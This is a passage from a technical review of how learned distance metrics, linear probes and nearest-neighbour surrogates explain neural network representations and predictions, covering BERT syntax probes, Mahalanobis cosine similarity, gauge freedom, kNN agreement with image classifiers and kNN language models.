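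In both sizes of BERT, links inside phrases such as "a major stir" had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. BERT thus seems to build sentence structure from the bottom up. In GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, both kinds of link appeared at about the same depth. The results cover only single-clause English sentences, and an automatic parser produced the parse trees.

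*Derivational Probing* also connects these layers to the model's behaviour. In a sentence beginning "The senators behind the brilliant architect", for example, BERT has to prefer the plural verb. The links to the main verb tended to form too early when BERT-base failed and too late when BERT-large failed. The paper infers that there is an optimal time for these links to form, but the evidence is weak because the two models failed on only 16 and 17 of 1,000 sentences and showed opposite patterns.

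### Learning weights on named features

Metric-learning encoding models (MLEMs) work in the opposite direction. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, took the plain distances between BERT's representations of whole sentences and learned which linguistic features predict them. For each pair of sentences, a list Δ has a 1 for every feature on which they differ and a 0 for every other feature. The predicted squared distance is

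ΔᵀWΔ,

where W is a positive semidefinite matrix with one row and one column per feature. The fit minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty on the size of W.

Suppose W gives clause type a weight of 9 and tense a weight of 4. The squared distance between "He smiles" and "He smiled" is then 4, while the squared distance between "He smiles" and "Who smiled?" is 13 because they differ in both features. An off-diagonal entry of −1 would reduce that second distance to 11, since the entry counts twice. Off-diagonal entries can therefore capture features whose joint effect is more or less than the sum of their separate effects. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) describes a version that includes such entries and maximises the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances. Jalouzot and colleagues used only a diagonal W, with no negative weights.

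A feature's importance was measured by how much the predictions worsened when its values were shuffled, with an adjustment for correlated features. Clause type (statement or question) mattered most at every layer, followed by subject type ("he" or "the boy"). The importance of tense peaked at layer 5, and the person of the subject became significant only from layer 7. The order of these four features was the same in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starts.

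The order also appeared in the layout of the representations. At layer 7, sentences in one dataset formed clusters by grammatical number. Each cluster split by which part of the sentence a clause was attached to, and then by verb.

An MLEM has to account for the entire distance, whereas a structural probe can use a few directions and discard the rest. A classifier might therefore detect a feature perfectly even though the feature has almost no importance in the MLEM. Jalouzot and colleagues suggest that features causing large separations have a role in the model's computations, because representations that are close together tend to have similar effects on later layers. The four-point example is a counterexample, because the network does not use the second coordinate even though that coordinate accounts for 94% of the average squared Euclidean distance between stored examples.

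### Comparing the directions of probes

The simplest linear probe has one direction w and gives each representation h the score wᵀh. A probe for truthfulness, for instance, should give higher scores to true statements than to false ones. Using the difference between two representations' scores as the distance between them gives the rank-one metric M = wwᵀ.

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend weighting this comparison by the total covariance Σ of the data:

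MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

The formula uses Σ where Mahalanobis distance uses its inverse, because it compares probe directions, not data points. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores across the data. Two directions can be almost perpendicular and still produce nearly the same scores if the data vary mainly along a component the two directions share.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, using AUROC to measure how well they separated positive from negative examples. They also measured how similar each probe was to a reference probe trained on the test dataset's own distribution. The table shows R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a linear fit on each similarity measure explains.

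| Language model and task | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama 70B, gender classification | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama 70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama 8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen 7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The correlations between neurons are essential to the fit. When Ying and colleagues kept only each neuron's variance, R² fell from 0.980 to 0.438 for truthfulness and from 0.936 to 0.002 for the general tasks. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage left both values unchanged.

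They also prove why the relationship is nearly a straight line. The proof assumes that the two classes are equally common and that a probe's scores are Gaussian within each class. The reference probe must point in the direction that best separates the classes relative to their pooled within-class covariance Σ_w, known as the Fisher direction. If δ is the difference between the class means, the probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the test data is

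s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣ_w w).

AUROC is then Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. If the reference probe has a signal-to-noise ratio of z, the similarity is

MCS = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4)),

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) as z grows. Both curves flatten as s increases, and the two effects largely cancel.

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | MCS for large z | AUROC | Line 0.5 + MCS/√π |
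|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The line fits less well when the conditions fail. Using Σ_w in place of the total covariance lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83, and using the difference between class means as the reference direction lowered it to 0.79. In simulations, R² fell to 0.84 when the datasets had different class proportions and to 0.67 when z varied between 0.1 and 2. The Gaussian assumption mattered less, as the line still fit in simulations that clearly violated it.

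In the real data, every estimate of z exceeded 20. Some of these estimates are probably inflated, because the smallest truthfulness dataset has only 371 examples and the Llama 70B layer has 8,192 neurons. The AUROC values don't have this problem, since Ying and colleagues measured them on a separate half of the data.

The method needs labelled examples from the new distribution to train the reference probe. Anyone who has those labels could measure the AUROC directly, so the result is less useful for predicting the AUROC than for deciding which measure of similarity between probes is meaningful.

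### Coordinates that the network leaves open

You can multiply a layer's representations by an invertible matrix D and undo the change in the next layer's weights. Physicists call this a gauge freedom. Multiplying by D leaves Mahalanobis distances unchanged but can change Euclidean distances. A probe's scores also stay the same if its direction changes to match, so Mahalanobis cosine similarity is unchanged too.

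Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, demonstrated this on small trained networks whose predictions stayed identical. In a network that reads digits, the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.72. This corresponds to replacing about 1.6 of the ten neighbours, fewer than the roughly 28% Cain reports, because the Jaccard index divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. A stronger change, in which D stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, had a larger effect and gave about 37% of CIFAR-10 images a different nearest neighbour.

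In the four-point example, if we multiply the first coordinate by 10 and move the network's threshold from 0.5 to 5, the network gives the same answers, but the query's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance changes from B to A. The fitted metric must change from diag(4, 0.1) to diag(0.04, 0.1) to keep its distances the same. Its largest weight is then on the second coordinate, which the network ignores.

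In general, M becomes D⁻ᵀMD⁻¹, where D⁻ᵀ is the transpose of D⁻¹. The principal directions and weights of M can change completely, while its rank and all the distances it defines stay the same. The eigenvalues of SM, where S is the total covariance, also stay the same. They describe the metric after whitening. In the example they are 1.04 and 0.38, which gives an effective rank of 1.65. The effective rank of M, however, changes from 1.05 to 1.69.

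A structural probe without a penalty can therefore recover the same distances after any such change, but a penalty on the entries of B favours some coordinates over others. MLEMs are more sensitive to these changes, which can alter the plain distances they are fitted to predict. Cain suggests whitening the representations first, which fixes the coordinates and so makes results comparable.

Training restricts the choice of coordinates, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours some versions of a network over others that compute the same outputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) analyses this for networks with a linear final layer and finds that the training procedure selects the coordinates. Plain distances in a trained network are therefore not arbitrary, but they partly reflect how it was trained. The same paper shows that sets of neighbours stay the same under a linear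 change if the gaps around them are large enough. If D stretches no direction more than κ times as much as another, a point's nearest neighbour stays the nearest when every other point is more than κ times as far away.

The next layer can undo an arbitrary D only if it starts with a linear operation, and Cain notes that the skip connections and normalisation steps in larger networks may limit the freedom further. There are also changes that whitening can't remove. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes a small network with four hidden units that respond most to directions 90 degrees apart, with negative responses set to zero. Rotating all four preferred directions together and adjusting the output weights leaves every output unchanged. For two inputs at right angles, the squared distance between representations is 2 if the inputs line up with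 the preferred directions and 1 if they fall halfway between them. The representations before and after the rotation are not linear transformations of each other, so even Mahalanobis distance may change.

### When the wrong model fits best

A flexible metric can also fit human judgments well even when the underlying representation is wrong. Avitan and Golan (2025) studied this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using 20 vision networks and a dataset in which people picked the odd one out of three photographs. For each network, they fitted a linear map to 4.5 million human choices, so that the two most similar images after the mapping would tend to be the two that people left together. With a full map, several networks predicted people's choices almost as well as human disagreement allows, and no network was significantly better than all the others.

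They then used each fitted network to simulate the human participants, with enough randomness to match how often people disagree. They fitted all 20 networks to the simulated choices from scratch and checked which one best predicted choices about new images. The network that generated the choices should predict best, but it did so in fewer than 20% of simulations with a few thousand choices, fewer than 50% with 100,000 and still fewer than 80% with 4.2 million. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time.

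Simple overfitting is unlikely to explain the errors, since the comparison used new images. Differences in the number of parameters don't explain them either, because reducing every network to 500 principal components didn't help. Recovery was worse for networks whose distances had changed most when Avitan and Golan fitted them to the human data, and for those whose fitted representations spread over many dimensions. The errors also favoured particular networks, such as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was often the best match for data that another network had generated.

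Less flexible maps made the right network easier to identify but predicted human choices less well. The metric with the highest predictive accuracy therefore tends to be the one that reveals least about the original representation. It helps to also report the score of the unfitted distance and how much the fitting changed the distances.

The exact percentages depend on the 20 networks and this one task. The test was also easier than real research in one respect, because the correct model was always among the candidates, whereas no artificial network is an exact model of human vision.

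### Controls

Random labels show how much a probe can achieve by memorising. NCA can fit even random labels when examples are few, so only scores on held-out examples are informative. If each example's label is drawn independently at random, no probe should beat chance on held-out examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a more demanding test in 2019, called a control task. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed on new sentences by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

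White and colleagues point out that this control doesn't suit parse trees, because it assigns labels to words while a tree belongs to a whole sentence. One could instead give each sentence the tree of another sentence of the same length and refit B. The probe could then learn only what such trees have in common, such as frequent links between adjacent words.

Untrained networks show how much of a score comes from the architecture, but it matters which parts are untrained. Hewitt and Manning kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layer that combines them, so the 17-point gap between that baseline and ELMo's first layer measures what training this layer added. Diego-Simón and colleagues used a randomly initialised language model, which is an easier baseline to beat because its word vectors are also untrained. In Jalouzot and colleagues' untrained BERT, the importance of each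 feature barely changed from layer to layer. The changes across layers in the trained model must come from training, although a feature can have some importance even in an untrained model.

Limiting the metric's rank shows how few directions are enough to fit the target but, as with NCA, only weakly protects against memorising. Fitting the real target and a random one at each rank would show whether the real target needs fewer directions than the random one.

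Held-out data should differ systematically from the training data, not just contain new examples. Syntactically linked words are often related in meaning, so a structural probe may rely partly on meaning. *Derivational Probing* acknowledges this problem and suggests testing on sentences of nonsense words, which keep the grammar but remove cues from meaning. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested their probe on 100 sentences built to contain nested clauses. In a two-dimensional projection, the words of the main clause formed almost the same pattern whether or not another clause interrupted them.

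A probe that passes these tests may still reveal little about what a model can do. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared the scores of three syntax probes, including the structural probe, with language models' performance on targeted tests of grammar, and found that the scores did not explain that performance.

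## Testing distances against the network's predictions

A metric can match parse trees or human judgments and still fail to predict the network's outputs. The direct test is to build a soft-kNN surrogate with the metric and count how often the surrogate's predictions match the network's. Agreement also depends on the stored examples, the tuning and the layer, so these have to stay the same when comparing distances.

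### A fair comparison

Suppose we want to know which of four distances best reproduces a trained classifier: raw-input distance, plain representation distance, shrunk Mahalanobis distance or a metric fitted with NCA. A fair procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on inputs from outside its training set. For each one, record the input, its representation at the chosen layer and the network's output.
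2. Split these records into stored examples, a tuning set and a test set.
3. Compute the covariance and fit NCA on the stored examples only, using the network's predicted classes as labels.
4. For each distance, try the same number of settings and keep the one with the highest agreement on the tuning set.
5. Measure agreement on the test set once.

Every surrogate predicts by a vote over the same stored examples and outputs. The table shows what remains to be fitted and tuned for each one. For reference, it also includes a linear readout, which is a simple classifier fitted to the same layer.

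| Predictor | Fitted on the stored examples | Chosen on the tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-input distance | nothing | k, T |
| Plain representation distance | nothing | k, T |
| Shrunk Mahalanobis distance | covariance | k, T, λ |
| NCA | map A | k, T, rank, penalty |
| Linear readout | weights and constants | penalty |

Equal tuning matters because some distances have more settings than others. With five candidate values per setting, plain distance has 25 combinations and NCA has 625. Luck inflates the best of 625 tuning scores more than the best of 25. The separate test set corrects for that, but it doesn't help a plain distance whose best temperature lies between two of its five candidates. Giving every distance 100 trials allows a finer search over the settings of the simpler ones.

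It is easy to introduce mismatches into these comparisons. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) compares k-NN with a linear classifier at each layer of a model, scoring how well each identifies which of 11 stimuli the model received. k-NN could use every example except the one being classified, while the linear classifier was trained on 80% of them to save computation, so a higher score for k-NN might come from the extra data. Both scores also measure agreement with the true labels, not with the model's output.

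A small difference between two distances is best tested with a paired comparison. Suppose that, on 5,000 test inputs, the surrogate using plain distance matches the network 4,700 times and the one using NCA matches it 4,730 times. If we treat these as two separate samples, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. But both surrogates ran on the same inputs, so the difference depends only on the inputs where exactly one of them matches the network. If NCA alone matches on 60 inputs and plain distance alone on 30, the difference of 30 has a standard error of about √90, or 9.5, so it exceeds three standard errors.

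### The linear readout as a reference

A typical classifier computes its class scores from the last hidden layer's representation h as Wh + b and picks the class with the highest score. The linear readout fits a new W and b on the stored examples to reproduce the network's outputs. The network's own W and b reproduce them exactly, so this layer contains everything the prediction requires.

If the readout agrees with the network on 99% of test inputs and soft-kNN agrees on 90%, missing information can't explain the gap. Either the metric gives the wrong directions too much weight, or voting is the wrong rule for this layer, perhaps because it needs more stored examples than a linear rule does.

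At earlier layers, the readout is less reliable because the rest of the network isn't linear. It may fail even if the layer contains all the information needed, and soft-kNN may do better, as it would on Goldberger and colleagues' concentric circles.

### Agreement when the network is right and when it is wrong

Cohen and colleagues split agreement into two scores:

- MC ("mutually correct") is the probability that k-NN gives the true label when the network does.
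- ME ("mutually erroneous") is the probability that k-NN gives the same answer as the network when the network is wrong.

Overall agreement is their weighted sum:

agreement = MC × accuracy + ME × (1 − accuracy).

For an accurate network, the sum depends almost entirely on MC. At 95% accuracy, an MC of 0.99 and an ME of 0.5 give 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, so the surrogate agrees with the network on about 96.6% of inputs even though it reproduces only half of the network's mistakes. A list of the true labels, which contains no information about the network, would agree on 95%.

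ME is therefore the better test of whether a surrogate copies the network or merely solves the same task. It is also less precise, because accurate networks make few mistakes. If a digit classifier gets 50 out of 10,000 images wrong, ME uses only those 50 images, and a value of 0.8 has a standard error of almost 0.06.

### Plain distances in image classifiers

Cohen and colleagues tested a 28-layer Wide-ResNet, a type of image classifier with unusually wide layers. They used k-NN to classify each test image by a vote among the 30 training images with the closest representations at the last hidden layer. They measured distance with L1, the sum of absolute differences between coordinates.

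| Dataset | Overall agreement | Different answers per 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9998 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9971 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.981 | 190 |

On CIFAR-10, MC was 0.999 and ME was 0.965. The network misclassified about 480 of the 10,000 test images, and k-NN repeated about 460 of those mistakes, so the two don't agree merely because both do well on an easy task.

Two other networks matched their neighbours less well. LeNet, an older and much smaller image classifier, had an ME of only about 0.8. The network with a single hidden layer had a high MC on MNIST, about 0.997, but all its other scores were much lower.

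A further experiment trained networks on random labels. The networks memorised the labels, but their test accuracy stayed at chance, so almost all agreement on test images had to come from shared mistakes. Agreement remained excellent on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and was about 0.85 on CIFAR-100, where two networks guessing independently would agree about 1% of the time.

The choice of k and distance hardly affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, k-NN classified 95.2% to 95.3% of images correctly for every k from 1 to 1,000, with either L1 or Euclidean distance, and projecting the 640 coordinates onto 64 principal components made no real difference. Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence that the match with the network is also robust, although these checks measured only accuracy, not how often k-NN and the network made the same prediction. Their networks also rescale every representation to length 1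 before the final layer, which may favour neighbour methods.

Agreement between k-NN and the network's predictions can't establish that the network bases its predictions on a k-NN search. The network's final layer is a linear rule by construction, and if the representations of each class form a tight cluster far from the others, a linear rule, k-NN and the nearest class mean all give the same answers.

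Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They want to guarantee an upper limit on a network's error rate. If the network is wrong on an input, either k-NN is wrong too or the two disagree, so the network's error rate can't exceed k-NN's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. They split the training data into five parts and trained five networks, each without one part. On the part each network had not trained on, they compared its predictions with those of k-NN using Euclidean distance at the last hidden layer.

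The disagreement was 1.8% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 20.2% for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100. The 20.2% probably includes a margin for sampling error, since the three terms of the transformer's guarantee add up to exactly the published limit. Without the margin, it would be about 18%. Both networks have a linear final layer, so the disagreement comes from the metric or the voting rule.

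Göring and colleagues don't report MC or ME. The ResNet-50 was wrong on about 4.3% of test images, so with a disagreement of 1.8%, ME could be anywhere from about 0.58 to 1.

Yadav and Chaudhuri found much lower agreement on CIFAR-10. Kenny and Keane (2019) also found much lower agreement in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, where they used plain distance as a baseline for a weighted distance. The table compares the four works' results on this dataset.

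| Work | Network | Where the distance applies | Neighbours | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 28-layer Wide-ResNet | last hidden layer | 30 | 99.7% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50 | last hidden layer | 1 to 21 | 98.2% |
| Yadav and Chaudhuri | 10-layer Wide-ResNet | last layer | 1 | 88.1% |
| Kenny and Keane | three convolutional layers | two layers before the output | 1 | 78.3% to 81.1% |

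The number of neighbours is unlikely to explain this spread, since Cohen and colleagues got the same accuracy with one neighbour as with 30. Depth is a more plausible explanation, because the deeper networks' predictions agree more with the nearest neighbours, both in this table and within Cohen and colleagues' results. The papers also differ in training, distance and layer, so the table can't isolate a single cause.

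Larger networks don't always agree more with k-NN, however. Göring and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of different widths. As width grew, k-NN's error fell steadily, but its disagreement with the network rose to a sharp peak near the width at which the network could just fit all its training data, and then dropped steeply. Damaging a network can also make its predictions differ from k-NN's. When random noise in the weights cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 67%, k-NN on the noisy representations was still right on 84% of images, so the two agreed on at most 83%.

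Yadav and Chaudhuri also measured where in the network agreement arises. On CIFAR-10, most of the rise from the first layer to the last took place in the main convolutional blocks, and agreement reached 75.6% by the end of them. It rose to 87.7% after the next pooling step. The difference between that and the last layer's 88.1% is too small to detect with 1,000 test images.

Deleting more neighbours before retraining had no clear effect on how many labels changed, so the neighbours weren't responsible for individual predictions, despite the agreement at the last layer. Removing helpful examples should raise the network's loss on the test image, a measure of its error, but the loss fell for about 70% of CIFAR-10 images. Yadav and Chaudhuri also deleted examples chosen by influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. This changed 19% to 23% of labels,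 about the same as deleting neighbours. The comparison is weak because they tested influence functions on only 100 images and searched only 1,000 training images.

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) applied k-NN to each of the 20 convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. The choice of layer affected accuracy much more than k did, and the deepest layer wasn't always the best. On CIFAR-10, k-NN came close to the network's accuracy at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15. Dong and colleagues describe the method as emulating the network's predictions, but they compare only accuracies, not how often the two make the same prediction. On MNIST, k-NN was more accurate than the network at almost every layer, so the two must have disagreed on some images.

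All these networks are small by current standards, and the datasets are old. Göring and colleagues also tested large pretrained image models on ImageNet, but measured only k-NN error there.

### Twin systems

Kenny and Keane use the term "twin system" for a neural network paired with a k-NN rule that explains its answers. Under the updated definition in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), the two run separately on the same dataset, and the k-NN rule uses information about what the network has learned, such as which features matter most.

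Their preferred method measures distances between contributions instead of activations. If the class scores are linear, the contribution of feature i is

cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the feature's value and wᵢ is its weight in the score of the class that the network predicts. For deeper networks, Kenny and Keane estimated contributions with DeepLIFT, a method that traces a class score back to the features.

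For two inputs with the same predicted class, the squared distance between their contributions is Σᵢ wᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)². This is a diagonal metric with entries wᵢ², so differences in features that strongly affect the class score contribute more to the distance. For inputs with different predicted classes, the two sets of contributions use different weights, so no single matrix M describes the distance.

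In the four-point example, let the score for class B be the first coordinate minus 0.5 and the score for class A be its negative. The first coordinate then has weight 1 for class B and −1 for class A. A query whose first coordinate is 0.49 falls barely within class A and has a contribution of −0.49. The stored examples have a contribution of 0 if they belong to class A and 1 if they belong to class B.

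| Distance | Squared distance to class A | Squared distance to class B |
|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate ignored | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Contributions | 0.24 | 2.22 |

The query is almost on the boundary, but the contributions place it far from class B because the network has assigned it to class A. The distance therefore uses the network's prediction for the query as an input. In an extreme case, one could append the predicted class to every representation as an extra coordinate with a huge weight. Any metric would then agree with the network almost perfectly without explaining anything about its predictions.

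In Kenny and Keane's tests on images, contributions raised agreement from 99.62% to 99.99% on MNIST and from 81.1% to 99.7% on CIFAR-10, both with 128 features. In the hardest test, where they trained a small network on features from a much larger pretrained one, agreement rose from 70.5% to 98.4%. An unknown part of these gains comes from using the predicted class.

Their tests on tabular data are more informative about fixed metrics, because some of the methods give each input feature a single weight for all queries. One such method, perturbation, sets the weight by how much the network's output changes when the feature's value changes slightly. These weights amount to a diagonal metric derived from the network that doesn't use the network's answer for the query.

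| Distance between inputs | Connect-4 positions | Nursery-school applications | Mean of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.812 | 0.790 | 0.911 |
| One weight per feature (perturbation) | 0.861 | 0.943 | 0.949 |
| Contributions (DeepLIFT) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

A single set of weights therefore closed a little over 40% of the average gap between the unweighted distance and perfect agreement. It didn't help on every dataset, and on thyroid disease data agreement fell from 0.988 to 0.974.

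The comparison favours the weighted methods in some respects. Kenny and Keane chose datasets and splits that were difficult for the unweighted distance, and they did not use cross-validation. They also removed training examples that the network misclassified, so the stored labels matched the network's answers. Keeping those examples lowered agreement but barely changed the ranking of the methods.

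### Images from unfamiliar classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, removed one class from the training data, for example all the 9s in MNIST, and then showed the network images of that class. Every label the network can give these images is wrong, so its prediction can't match the label of the nearest training image because both are correct.

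The table shows how often the network gave an unfamiliar image the label of its nearest training image, averaged over several held-out classes. Robust networks are those trained to keep the same prediction when the input changes slightly.

| Distance and network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, ordinary | 49% | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| Pixels, robust | 59% | 34% | 29% | 4% |
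| Features, ordinary | 50% | 82% | 66% | 12% |
| Features, robust | 58% | 82% | 72% | 16% |
| Uniform guessing | 11% | 11% | 5% | 1% |

(CIFAR-100 here has 20 broad classes, of which 19 remain after the removal.)

Raw-input distance predicts the network's answers better than chance, but is a poor surrogate for the network on colour photographs. The feature results are harder to interpret because the features come from the last layer of a separate network. Yang and colleagues treated them as a new version of the dataset, so the 82% doesn't measure agreement at a hidden layer of the network under test.

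Results varied greatly depending on which class was held out. With pixel distance and an ordinary network, the match was 76% for 4s and 27% for 1s. Yang and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that similarities between classes, such as 4s and 9s, may contribute.

Robust training raised the match even though the unfamiliar images were far outside the small regions where it keeps the network's answers constant. In 186 of 190 models, fewer than 2% of unfamiliar images were as close to their nearest training image as the closest altered version of that training image that fooled the network. Robust networks' predictions also matched the nearest training image more often on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs (1.35 times as often on CIFAR-10). All these tests used Euclidean distance.

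### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In 2020 Khandelwal and colleagues introduced kNN-LM, which adds a soft-kNN vote to such a model. It stores the model's representation of every context in a large body of text, together with the token that came next. For a new context, it takes a vote over the nearest stored contexts and predicts the next token from a weighted average of that vote and the model's own probabilities.

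In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) tested this on a model with 268 million parameters. The store contained nearly 150 million contexts and took up about 300 gigabytes, and each token was predicted using a vote among 1,024 neighbours. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the true next token, so lower values are better. Adding the vote reduced the model's perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17.

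This improvement is evidence that the vote and the model make different predictions, because averaging identical predictions would not change them. If one could always pick whichever of the two gave the true token the higher probability, perplexity would fall to 14.23.

The vote helped most when it used the output of the last attention step, just before the model's final block. At the final hidden layer, from which the model computes its own scores, adding the vote reduced perplexity only to 20.73. The vote may be closer to the model's predictions there, but Xu and colleagues did not measure agreement between the two.

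They also trained new linear readouts on both layers to predict the true next tokens. The readout from the final hidden layer had a perplexity of 20.92, better than the model's own 21.75, so it can't be an exact copy of the model. A reference readout should therefore be trained to predict the network's outputs. Averaging the model's predictions with those of the readout from the attention step gave about 55% of the improvement from kNN-LM, without any stored examples.

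The vote alone had infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to any token that none of the 1,024 neighbours has, and sometimes that token is the true one. Comparing the vote with the model's probabilities on a log scale would fail in the same way, because the model gives every token some probability. A surrogate for a language model therefore has to reserve a little probability for tokens that none of the neighbours has.

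Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found that the disagreement depends on how often a token occurs in the store. They used GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and tuned k and the temperature on separate data. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times, the vote gave the true token a lower probability on average than the model did, and the gap was largest below 1,000 occurrences. For more common tokens, the vote's probability was higher or about the same.

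Most rare tokens didn't appear among the neighbours when they were the correct answer. Changing k didn't remove the gap, and raising the temperature widened it. Compressing the stored vectors may be part of the problem, since it introduced larger errors for rare tokens. Because common tokens dominate any average, a surrogate for a language model could have high overall agreement and still be unreliable on rare words. Reporting agreement separately by token frequency would reveal this.

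*MLP Memory* (2025) reverses the direction of imitation by training a small network to output the probabilities that the vote would give. This avoids the search and the store, which can take up nearly 500 gigabytes even for a small version of GPT-2.

These works judge the vote by how well it predicts real text. To build a surrogate, one would replace the stored tokens with the model's own predictions and compare the vote with the model's output on new contexts.

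### Untested comparisons

No published study appears to compare raw-input, plain, shrunk Mahalanobis and NCA distances with the predictions of one network, or to report an agreement score for shrunk Mahalanobis distance or NCA on a network's hidden layer. In the closest studies, Lee and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance and Touza tested NCA, but both measured only accuracy. Kenny and Keane measured agreement, but their fixed metrics had only one weight per input feature. Göring and colleagues leave other metrics to future work.

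The last hidden layer of a deep image classifier is a poor place to start testing learned metrics, because plain distance already matches nearly all of the network's predictions. In Cohen and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, even a perfect metric could have corrected only 29 mismatches out of 10,000 predictions. A learned metric can improve much more on plain distance in earlier layers, in shallow networks, and in the small transformer on CIFAR-100. In the transformer, plain distance fails to match almost a fifth of the predictions at a layer where a linear readout could in principle reproduce them all.

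## Why a tuned metric can still miss the predictions

When soft-kNN fails to reproduce a network's predictions, fitting a better metric helps only if the metric is the cause. The voting rule, the layer or a shortage of examples can also cause the failure, and no choice of M can fix some of these problems. The causes produce different patterns of mistakes in the surrogate, and suitable experiments can tell them apart.

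### Fitting to the true labels

A metric fitted to true labels has no reason to copy the network's errors. Suppose that a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and that two metrics give these surrogates:

| Surrogate | Correct answers repeated (of 900) | Errors repeated (of 100) | Errors corrected | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 890 | 80 | 5 | 89.5% | 97.0% |
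| Q | 895 | 30 | 60 | 95.5% | 92.5% |

P is the better copy of the network, but NCA with true labels would favour Q, because its objective is expected accuracy.

When labels cause the mismatch, the surrogate is typically more accurate than the network, or has a high MC and a low ME. The surrogate uses labels both to fit the metric and in the vote, so replacing them with the network's outputs in one place at a time shows which use is responsible. If replacing only the labels used in the vote makes the surrogate match the network's predictions, the metric was already adequate.

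### The range of an average

Soft-kNN averages the stored answers with non-negative weights, so no metric can take its output outside their range. Suppose that a network computes f(x) = x, and that the stored examples are x = 0 and x = 1, with answers 0 and 1. At x = 3 the network outputs 3. If M is the single number m, the squared distances are 9m and 4m, and the vote is

1/(1 + exp(−5m/T)).

The vote is 0.62 when m/T is 0.1 and 0.993 when m/T is 1. It never exceeds 1, however large m becomes, so every metric leaves an error of at least 2.

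The limit is tighter when the network has several outputs. If the stored outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two entries of any average add up to 1, so the vote can't return (1, 1), even though each entry on its own is within the stored range.

Averages can also be wrong just inside the edges of the stored range. Suppose the same network has stored examples at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with M = 1 and T = 2. At x = 2 the vote is exactly 2, because the examples on either side balance. At x = 0 every other example has a higher value, so the vote is 0.52 instead of 0. A lower temperature reduces this error, but it can't make the vote reach an output outside the stored range.

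Wilson's example of turned faces shows where a learned metric helps. With many photographs at 59 and 61 degrees, even raw-input distance is enough to predict an angle of 60 degrees. A network can also predict 60 degrees after training only on angles far from it. An average of the stored angles, weighted by the network's learned similarity, could do the same if those angles lie on both sides of 60, but not if they all lie below 50, because no average of them would reach 60.

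For classifiers, the problem often affects the probabilities but not the predicted class. If the most confident stored example has a probability of 0.95, the vote can't match a network output of 0.999, but it can still pick the same class. Researchers who measure only whether the predicted classes agree will miss the error.

The test requires no fitting. For each test input, it measures how far the network's output lies outside the range of the stored outputs. The surrogate's error is at least that distance, whatever M is. This limit no longer applies if weights can be negative. For instance, weights of 3 on the example at 1 and −2 on the example at 0 also add up to 1, and they give exactly 3.

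### One matrix for the whole space

A single M applies the same weights everywhere. This was enough in the four-point example because the network used the same coordinate at every point. The exclusive-or (XOR) rule is a simple case where no single M works.

In a square with corners (±1, ±1), the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) form the "same-sign" class, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) form the "mixed-sign" class. Each corner differs from the other corner in its class in both coordinates, but from each corner in the other class in only one.

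Let a and b be the vectors that the map A produces from (2, 0) and (0, 2). The squared distances are then

- ‖a + b‖² between the same-sign corners,
- ‖a − b‖² between the mixed-sign corners,
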